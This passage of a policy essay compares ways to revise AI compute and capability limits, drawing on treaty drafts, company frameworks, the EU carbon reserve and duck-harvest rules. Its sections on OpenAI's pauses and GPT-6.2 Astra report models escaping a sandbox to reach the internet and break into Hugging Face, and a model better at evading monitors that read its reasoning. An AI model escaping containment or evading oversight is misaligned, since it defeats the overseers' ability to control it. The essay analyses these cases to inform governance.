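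A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress it has to correct for. Under a cap that binds everyone, developers would have no new, larger models to learn from. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* summarises a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains also depend on the size of the model. It contrasts an estimated 22,000-fold improvement over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations. That amount of compute is far below any cap under discussion, so the result cannot be used to correct the rates above, but it suggests that a rate measured on the largest models may be too high for smaller ones.

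Efficiency doesn't grow smoothly either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single change, the move to the transformer architecture. A formula with a constant rate would leave the cap too high after such a discovery and might lower it too quickly in years with smaller gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold, and that much of the progress may come from better training data. If so, a regulator who watched only for new algorithms would miss much of the growth in efficiency.

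### Caps that rise a little every day

The simplest automatic rule is a cap that rises slightly every calendar day. It is meant to avoid the sudden jump in capability that could follow a pause, when every developer starts a much larger run at once. Companies can plan around the published dates, and the rule doesn't depend on an estimate that people could dispute. Advocates would combine it with a fast procedure for lowering the cap when someone discovers a more efficient method, subject to a vote by an international board of experts.

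Efficiency gains make effective compute grow much faster than the cap itself. A cap that rose by a hypothetical 0.1% a day would grow by 44% in a year. If efficiency tripled in the same period, effective compute at the cap would grow 4.3 times, and if efficiency improved sixteenfold, it would grow 23 times. The cap would have to fall by 0.3% a day to keep effective compute constant while efficiency tripled. A daily rise therefore makes sense only if the regulator wants capability to increase, and the regulator should set the rate in terms of effective compute.

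### Caps that fall as algorithms improve

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using capability tests to decide how far to lower a compute threshold. Whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best, an expert panel can lower the threshold. Suppose the first model to reach a certain score took 10²⁶ operations and a later one took 2 × 10²⁵. If the panel lowered the threshold in the same proportion, it would fall to a fifth of its previous level.

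This rule follows measured progress, so the panel does not have to guess a rate. But it depends on developers revealing what they can do. A company that finds a cheaper method would have a strong reason to hide it, since disclosure would lower its own limit. A single model tuned to the tests could also lower the cap for everyone. The panel could reduce that problem by requiring the same fall in several models or several scores. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin until testing improves, and leave open which tests to use.

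Draft treaties start from very different levels. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), proposed training limits range from 10²¹ operations, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10²⁵, the level favoured by the campaign group PauseAI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses 10²⁷ as an example, along with a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. The highest training limit is a million times the lowest. Even if efficiency grew sixfold every year, closing that gap would take almost eight years, so for some time the starting level would matter more than the revision rule.

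MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed of these proposals. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors of both countries. Because many existing models were trained with more operations than the limit allows, the draft would also limit further training on any model that predates the agreement to 10²³ operations.

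Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. They chose 10²⁴ partly because it is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used for DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model at the time of writing, and partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. How long the buffer lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. As a hypothetical example, if models became dangerous at the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations with today's methods, a cap of 10²⁴ would keep them below that level for about two years if algorithms improved threefold a year, 15 months if they improved sixfold, and ten months if they improved sixteenfold.

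The draft has no formula for lowering the cap. Inspectors would instead learn about new methods from the runs they monitor, and the coalition would restrict research on better algorithms so that the cap loses its effect more slowly. The head of the coalition's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could withhold approval and restore a cap that the technical staff considered too high.

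Any of these rules also needs a stable way of counting operations. Scher and colleagues would count the higher of the raw number and its equivalent at a standard numerical precision, so that a developer gains nothing by changing the number format. *Keep the Future Human* would add the compute of a larger model to that of a smaller one trained on its outputs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that regulators regularly update both these accounting standards and the thresholds. If regulators change both at once, they should also publish the new threshold under the old counting method, so that others can tell whether the limit has become stricter.

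### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A relative threshold rises as the frontier advances. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares relative and fixed thresholds by forecasting how many models each would cover.

| Threshold | Forecast | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁵ operations | Total models above it by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
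| Fixed at 10²⁶ operations | Total models above it by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | New models covered each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | – |

The number of models that cross the fixed thresholds each year also keeps rising, which could overwhelm a regulator that has to examine every one. The relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload roughly constant, because about the same number of models cross it each year. These forecasts date from April 2025 and extend earlier trends in spending and computing, so the steady count under the relative threshold is more useful than the exact totals.

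Keeping the workload steady means that the threshold stops covering runs it once covered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If the largest run today used 10²⁶ operations and the threshold were a tenth of that, two years of such growth would raise the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ and the threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁶. A developer could then repeat today's largest run without notifying anyone, whether or not society had learned to cope with such models. If efficiency also tripled each year, the developer could match today's best model with about 10²⁵ operations.

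A limit set relative to the largest training run so far is much better suited to reporting duties than to a ban. If nobody may exceed a tenth of the record, the record can never change, so the limit is effectively a fixed number. If developers may train at up to twice the record, each run at the limit doubles the limit for the next one. Two such runs a year would quadruple the cap annually, even if the models failed every safety test.

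### The market stability reserve

The European Union already uses an automatic revision rule in its carbon market. Under its emissions trading system, power plants, factories and other businesses need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the Union limits how many allowances it issues. After the financial crisis of 2008, a large surplus of allowances built up. The price was well below €10 a tonne in 2015, when the Union decided to create the market stability reserve (Budín, 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*). The reserve, which has operated since 2019, takes allowances out of future auctions when too many are in circulation and returns some when they become scarce.

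BNT's Bulgarian news report *Еврокомисията предлага първите промени в търговията с емисии в Съюза* gives the outer trigger levels as 1,096 million and 400 million allowances. The full rule is law and has four bands.

| Allowances in circulation | Action over the following year |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The reserve takes in 24% of the total |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes in the excess over 833 million |
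| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

The second band prevents a sudden jump in withdrawals. At 1,096 million, 24% of the total and the excess over 833 million are both 263 million. If the 24% rate applied all the way down to 833 million, one extra allowance in circulation could trigger the withdrawal of 200 million.

Each May, the European Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation for the previous year. A Commission notice on EUR-Lex gives the 2024 total as 1,148,049,585. This was above the upper trigger, so the reserve took in 24%, or about 275.5 million, between September 2025 and August 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* gives the 2025 total as 1,023,494,202. This fell into the second band, and Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw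 another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports the resulting withdrawal of 190.5 million, which began in September 2026. Although the calculation is quick, the count from the end of 2024 was still determining auction volumes 20 months later.

In a statement carried by WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026), the Commission says the reserve has dealt with the surplus and helped to restore confidence. By the end of 2024, the Union had also permanently cancelled 3.2 billion allowances under a rule that limits the reserve's holdings to 400 million. However, the Commission is judging an instrument it designed and runs. A smaller surplus also does not by itself show how much the reserve contributed, because emissions and the supply of allowances were changing too.

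Lawmakers have repeatedly revised the formula. Mondaq's *Reforming The Market Stability Reserve* describes amendments in 2018 and 2023 and two more proposals in 2026, by which time the reserve also had to serve industrial competitiveness and energy security. In April 2026, the Commission proposed ending the cancellations because the old surplus had largely gone. On 20 October, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to keep them instead and raise the limit to 700 million, according to Kefeli (2026), in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*. They had yet to adopt the change formally.

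*The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (van Thuyne, 2026) describes a separate July proposal that would halve the 24% rate and make the rule's parameters decline every year. Months before that proposal, BloombergNEF's *EU Carbon Market* (2025) had assumed in its base case that the 24% rate would last until 2030. Fixed trigger levels go out of date in a shrinking market, much as a fixed compute cap does when algorithms improve.

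### What an AI cap could borrow

Some of this design would work for AI. A regulator could publish its indicator on a known date and use a formula that anyone can check. It could also keep the cap unchanged while the indicator stays within a wide band, and adjust it gradually, without a sudden jump, once the indicator leaves that band. The many amendments suggest that a legislature should expect to rewrite the formula every few years, including for reasons that have little to do with its original purpose.

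The indicator is much harder to transfer to AI. The Union issues every allowance and can count those that businesses have used, yet even the number in circulation depends on definitions. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026) puts that number at 874 million at the end of 2025. With that figure, the rule would withdraw 41 million allowances instead of 190.5 million, so a 15% difference in the count would reduce the withdrawal by almost four fifths. AI risk has no register or agreed unit, and the measurements that might stand in for it often differ by far more than 15%.

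Mistakes are also easier to correct in the carbon market. If the reserve withdraws too many allowances, it can return them later unless the Union has cancelled them, but a regulator cannot withdraw a dangerous model that someone has already copied. The reserve also differs in that it can make the overall limit on emissions stricter but not looser, whereas a revisable AI cap has to be able to move both ways. This is because lawmakers decide separately how many allowances the Union issues, and the reserve can only hold some of them back for a time or cancel them.

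This kind of automatic rule therefore best suits AI quantities that a regulator can count, such as the number of models above a reporting threshold. A hypothetical rule might raise the threshold if more than 20 new models crossed it in a year, lower it if fewer than 10 did, and otherwise leave it unchanged. With 14 to 16 models a year, as Kumar and Manning forecast for their relative threshold, the threshold would stay the same. The regulator would have a steady number of models to examine but would still have to test them to find out whether any were dangerous.

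## Raising a limit once safeguards are shown

A regulator can also make a limit depend on evidence about safeguards instead of a date or a formula. The limit stays fixed until the developer demonstrates the specified safeguards, then rises to the next level, where a stricter requirement applies. By contrast, a cap that increases daily keeps rising unless somebody intervenes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer with 10,000 agents has about 10 serious incidents a quarter and its monitoring misses 4 of them. The regulator announces that the developer may run 20,000 agents once the monitoring catches 90% of planted incidents in two successive quarters. Twice as many agents would cause about 20 incidents a quarter, but the monitoring would miss only 2, half as many as before. The rule gives the developer a reason to improve its monitoring, but also an equally good reason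 to prefer planted incidents that are easy to find, so the regulator should do the planting.

### From if-then commitments to company frameworks

The mechanism grew out of if-then commitments, which Karnofsky helped develop in 2023. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a developer commits to having risk mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if the mitigations are not ready. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The developer could deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not even keep the model. In practice, it would have to stop training at the first warning signs, before the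 model acquires the capability.

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett therefore proposed a scheme for the whole industry. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who also pause related work. They resume only when their precautions reach agreed safety thresholds.

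By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published voluntary if-then frameworks. OpenAI's first version barred further development of any model still rated "critical" after mitigations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that bar with a requirement that models reaching the Critical level have sufficient safeguards, both during development and before release.

Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, which dropped the pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision to pause now also depends on Anthropic's competitive position, so the company may continue development when competition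 is closest, which is also when it has the most reason to take less care over safety.

### The proposals of November 2026

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki asks developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must concretely achieve before going beyond it. As an example of such a milestone, he suggests a successor to today's monitoring of the chain of thought. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate models near the limit and how to attack the safety cases for them. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)

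Pachocki considers the matter urgent because AI may soon transform pretraining research. He thinks a sudden surge of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as early as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. Unlike an if-then commitment, his limit does not start from a known danger.

In an essay for OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles: limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. For the first threshold, they would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they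 have grown more capable.

Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as human capabilities improve and as confidence in safety techniques grows. It is unclear how to apply the condition about human capabilities. If these include what people can do with AI tools, every stronger model helps to justify the next one. The essay also has no provision for lowering the limits, even if models become still harder to monitor.

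Amodei had published his own proposal a few hours earlier. He wants a law requiring companies at or near the frontier to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. According to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, the authorities could then block training, internal use or release under clearly defined procedures.

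Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, his plan would have a qualified agency set the thresholds and let it stop a model that passes one without matching improvements in safety. Such thresholds track danger more closely than compute caps do, but capability tests come late. To stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model, the agency has to act on a forecast.

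| | Pachocki | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Developers, by agreement | Developers, through shared standards; society settles how far AI should surpass people | Lawmakers and a qualified agency |
| What evidence counts | A concrete advance in monitoring | Sufficient safeguards, with monitorability first | Risk assessments, outside tests, and safety gains that match the gains in capability |
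| Who verifies | Not specified | Not specified | Agencies or licensed testers, with embedded evaluators inside the companies |
| What follows a breach | Not specified | Not specified | The authorities can block training, internal use or release; companies stay liable for harm |

The two OpenAI proposals don't say what happens if a developer breaches the common limit, which is a serious gap. A developer that crossed the limit would have a stronger model than its rivals, who would then have little reason to stay below the limit themselves. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, but standards protect those companies only if someone enforces them. An agreement among competitors may also need government support because of antitrust law.

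### Waiting periods

Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. He thinks current models cannot do this without people but may be able to soon. Under his proposal, a much more capable model could not help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Researchers would use the time to study the new model before it influences the next one.

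If each new model has to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, models that build their successors could go through at most four to six generations a year, however fast training becomes. With a wait of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out, the maximum is 26. Neither wait would slow research much at today's pace, because people and older models can continue the work in the meantime, but the rule would guard against a sudden acceleration.

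The wait limits the number of steps in a year but not their size. The definition of "much more capable" also matters, because a developer could divide a large advance into several models, none much better than the one before. The exemption for safety work is hard to apply, because a model that finds errors in training code makes training both safer and more productive, and somebody has to decide which purpose counts.

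A waiting period also places the burden of proof differently from the rest of Amodei's plan. It ends automatically unless the agency finds a reason to extend it, so the developer gains time to gather evidence about the model but doesn't have to produce any. This makes a waiting period easier to administer than a safeguards test but also weaker.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

No government has required any of the pauses so far. OpenAI's began after a July 2026 test in which its models ran without their usual guardrails in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models used a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which it defines partly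 as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September, a different model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot.

The table covers the voluntary measures of both companies up to the beginning of December.

| Measure | What the company wanted first | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger, attack-tested research environments and wider monitoring | Yes, in August |
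| OpenAI: hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to assess behaviour, tests of the safeguards, more evidence of alignment | Yes, on 28 August |
| OpenAI: pause in training its most capable models | Security tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | Yes, on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | A model that stays within what users authorise | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November |
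| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model delayed from November | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | No; start planned for January |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with capability research | Nothing beyond the passing of time | No; the trial continues |

There is little evidence to support the August restart. On 18 August, OpenAI still wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest run (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It resumed the run ten days later because, it says, new safety and security requirements were by then in place. Those requirements concern the environment around the model. A more secure environment is a good reason to accept more uncertainty about a model's alignment, but it does not reduce that uncertainty.

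OpenAI published more about the restart in October. It had directed teams of its own agents to try to break out of the research environment, and they found flaws in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. After the repairs, it reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That wording does not rule out routes that take more effort. The repairs also do not show how many flaws remain, and a stronger model may find some that these agents missed.

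OpenAI therefore added a further safeguard to the repairs by training frontier models without live internet access, giving them a stored copy of web material to practise on. In effect, it replaced the pause in training with a limit on what the models can reach. This limit is probably the most convincing part of the restart, because it depends less on how the models behave. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but doesn't say what those safeguards would be.

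The monitoring had also worked during a real incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new system, which raised an alarm about half an hour after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence, since engineers who build a monitor after an incident will naturally make sure it catches that incident.

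Outsiders could not confirm much of this when training resumed. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had described weaknesses found in a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

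OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from there to customers, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

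### Anthropic's delay

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic held that its most capable models required no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By November it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller research continues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

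Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is not good enough, but it has not published a measure of "good enough". The number of fixed problems is not an adequate measure without an estimate of how many are left and how serious they are. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also end them without breaking a promise.

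Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one. The commentary notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, among the investor risks in its stock-market prospectus. It accepts that some delay probably did occur, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay held back a future model but did not interrupt current sales, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November.

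The 14-day rule is even harder to observe, because the company decides which work counts as safety research. METR's staff inside Anthropic could in principle check both the rule and the January decision. That would make the trial much more informative if they examine the logs and publish what they find.

### A limit without a number

None of the November proposals gives a value for the first limit. Diario TI, drawing on The Next Web, criticizes Altman and Brockman for this, and Amodei leaves the thresholds to an agency. Pachocki comes closest to giving a number. He expects important new capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not propose stopping there. Until someone specifies a limit, every developer can support the principle without changing its plans.

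Karnofsky answers such complaints by comparing early commitments to a minimum viable product, which a company releases early to find out what is wrong with it. He would ask critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on whether companies list the open questions and eventually resolve them. This works well for a company's own procedures, which it can start using while they are still vague, but nobody can comply with or break a common limit until it has a value. A provisional number with an early review date would fit Karnofsky's approach better than a principle without a number.

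### Softer criteria under competition

A company that writes its own conditions can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards level it calls ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without fully doing so, having set general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision, with earlier versions available on its website.

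Some revisions reflect what a company has learned, and outsiders often can't tell these from concessions to competition, though timing can help. Anthropic made its change about seven months before the release, which makes it look less like a response to that particular model. A change made a week before a model failed the old test would be much more suspicious. The February 2026 revision mentions competitors openly, so outsiders don't have to rely on timing to judge it.

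GPT-6.2 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI had withheld its predecessor because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company. That decision was costly, and it suggests that these conditions can stop a release. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, reports that it shows more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects this kind of monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, though he grants that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

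Thirteen days after that release, Altman and Brockman proposed monitorability as the condition for passing the first threshold. A rule against any decline in monitorability might have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra, but one requiring only that all the safeguards together be sufficient might have allowed it, since OpenAI had also strengthened its other protections. How much a monitorability condition restrains developers depends on such details, which the companies have yet to settle.

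Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, and a 90-day halt would use up all of it. A waiting period delays a company less than a halt of the same length, because other research continues, but a company that adopted one alone would still be set back with every new model. This is a good argument for a rule that binds everyone, and a reason not to expect much from voluntary limits.

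Making a rule binding requires governments, and their first reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

### Rules written by incumbents, and regulators who err

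Another objection is that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In social media remarks relayed by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating laboratories with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep newcomers out. Scientific American notes that sceptics saw business strategy in one of Anthropic's calls for a pause, which came days after the company had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that government, academia and civil society help set risk thresholds, so that companies do not decide alone what is safe enough.

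Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses the concern that the rule favors incumbents, since a start-up would face no new duties until it approached the frontier. A capability threshold also stops the leader first, which gives the others time to catch up. Incumbents gain an advantage later, when a challenger reaches the threshold and has to produce the same evidence with less money, fewer specialists and no history with the regulator. Published tests and licensed testers with fixed fees would make it easier for challengers to produce that evidence. The risk of favoring incumbents is greater under OpenAI's plan, because the companies that agree on the standard would also decide what counts as meeting it.

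The companies' lobbying deserves as much attention as their essays. Diario TI cites Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight. It also mentions a draft bill from Anthropic, reported in October, that would have overridden state laws. In his November essay, Amodei says he wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed. Either Anthropic changed its position within weeks or the essay does not describe what the company's lobbyists ask for.

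Le Pogam also calls the regulator a single point of failure, and says that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency with the power to block models may reject a safe one for political reasons, or approve a dangerous one because its staff did not understand the tests. Officials also tend to get more blame for disasters they allowed than for unseen benefits they prevented, which would make them too strict.

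Either an agency or the developer has to judge the evidence under any version of this mechanism, and the developer loses money every week the limit stands. Amodei's plan has some protection against an agency that is too lenient, since states could set stricter rules and companies would remain liable for harm even after an approval. It has less protection against an agency that is too cautious. Clearly defined procedures for blocking a model would help, as would requiring the agency to publish the evidence behind each refusal.

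### Are the proposals too weak?

Thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that it would stop anyone. He doesn't see how to require risk reports without letting a reluctant company comply only on paper, and notes that Anthropic keeps one framework for California's law alongside its own policy. Mandatory tests have the same weakness if a bad result has no consequence. The power to block a model is meant to provide one, but it will do so only if the agency knows in advance what result should make it act.

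Thezvi also objects to the plan's assumption that careful companies can make the risks very small. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but does not explain how it would recognise that point. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Amodei's main argument against a pause, that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, does not apply in that case. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, still apply, but Thezvi disputes that belief.

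The measures also look small compared with the time Amodei estimates safety research needs. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a ninth of a year. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would add up to a year only after four to six generations of models, and only if each period delayed the next model by its full length.

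## What catch and hunting limits teach

Rules for revising AI limits have almost no track record, whereas wildlife and fisheries agencies have been revising hunting and catch limits for decades. Those agencies also work with late and uncertain evidence, because they cannot count every animal, their counts are months old by the time the resulting limits take effect, and experts disagree about how much harm hunting does. The duck, fish and whale rules described here are all in use, although the commission that developed the whaling rule has never applied it to commercial whaling.

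### Ducks: rival models and yearly counts

Since 1995, the United States has regulated duck hunting through adaptive harvest management, a method in which managers check their predictions against each new count and adjust. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) lists the method's four parts: a few packages of regulations, several rival models of the duck population, a weight for each model reflecting how much managers trust it, and a stated objective. For mallards, which make up a large part of the national harvest, the objective is the largest total harvest over the long run, which requires keeping the population healthy.

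The original models for midcontinent mallards reflected two disagreements among biologists. The first was whether hunting deaths are additive, meaning every duck shot is an extra death, or compensatory, meaning hunters mostly kill birds that would have died anyway, at least up to a point. The second was whether crowding reduces the number of young strongly or weakly. The stronger this effect, the faster a population thinned by hunting recovers. Combining the possible answers gave four models, which all started with the same weight.

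The yearly cycle originally worked as follows:

1. In spring, crews counted breeding ducks and the ponds they depend on.
2. Analysts compared the count with each model's prediction and used Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the models that had come closest.
3. For every combination of duck numbers, pond numbers and weights, a computer program worked out which package would give the largest expected harvest over the long run.
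4. The agency announced the package for that year's numbers, and the states set their seasons within it.
5. Analysts used each model to predict the next spring's population, and the cycle began again.

The packages are called restrictive, moderate and liberal, and the agency can also close the season. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration routes, the liberal package allows 60 days of hunting and six ducks a day, and the restrictive package allows 30 days and three ducks a day.

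A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the weights change. Suppose the additive models predict 7 million mallards and the compensatory models predict 8 million, both with a standard error of 0.8 million, and the crews count 7.2 million. That count is 1.6 times as likely if the additive prediction is right than if the compensatory one is. If both sets of models started with a weight of 50%, the additive models now get 62% and the compensatory models 38%.

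The real weights changed quickly for one question and slowly for the other. The table combines the equal starting weights described in Johnson (2011), *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, with figures from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005) and the agency's reports for the 2017 and 2022 seasons.

| Season | Weight on weak crowding effects | Weight on additive hunting deaths |
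|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2005 | 91% | 58% |
| 2017 | Over 99% | 71% |
| 2022 | Over 99% | 72% |

Both shifts favoured caution, and Johnson reports that by 2007 they had made the harvest policy more conservative than in the early years. But the last update, in 2019, still gave a 28% probability to the hypothesis that hunting deaths are compensatory. The odds in favour of additive deaths had risen from even to about 2.6 to 1 in 24 years, an average gain of 4% a year. If an AI regulator learned as much from each quarter's data as the duck managers did from each year's, it would take six years to move from even odds to 72% confidence in one of two hypotheses.

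The duck managers could have learned faster by deliberately varying the regulations, as in an experiment. In *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, Johnson and Kendall (2002) compared that approach with the existing one and expected little improvement in long-run results.

Shifting the weights also can't help if every model is wrong. All four models underestimated the change in the population from 1998 to 1999. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service thought they might have lacked an important factor. The agency also warns that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with its biological assumptions. By the report for the 2024 season, the agency had replaced the four models with a single one that estimates how strong the disputed effects are.

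### What 25 years of liberal seasons show

The duck rule has rarely changed the limit. It produced a liberal season after crews counted 11.89 million mid-continent mallards in 2016, and another after they counted 6.22 million in 2023. A podcast episode from Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with many hunters among its members, looks back on 25 years of liberal regulations. HuntingLife reports a 2026 count of 5.9 million mallards, 26% below the long-term average, yet Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* forecasts liberal seasons again in 2027–28.

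Biologists quoted in the outlook say that drought and wetland loss affect duck numbers far more than current hunting does. If so, keeping the same package is the right response to a falling count. But 25 years of the same package is little evidence of how well the rule would work if hunting became the problem.

The managers have also had to adjust the rule when they changed what they counted. In 2003, at the states' request, the agency agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Five years later it stopped counting Alaskan birds, so it had to convert the threshold. Its first figure, 5.25 million, would have increased the number of closed seasons by 70%. It settled on 4.75 million, which simulations showed would keep the strategy's performance the same. An AI regulator would likewise need to recalculate its thresholds each time it changed a benchmark or its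 definition of an incident.

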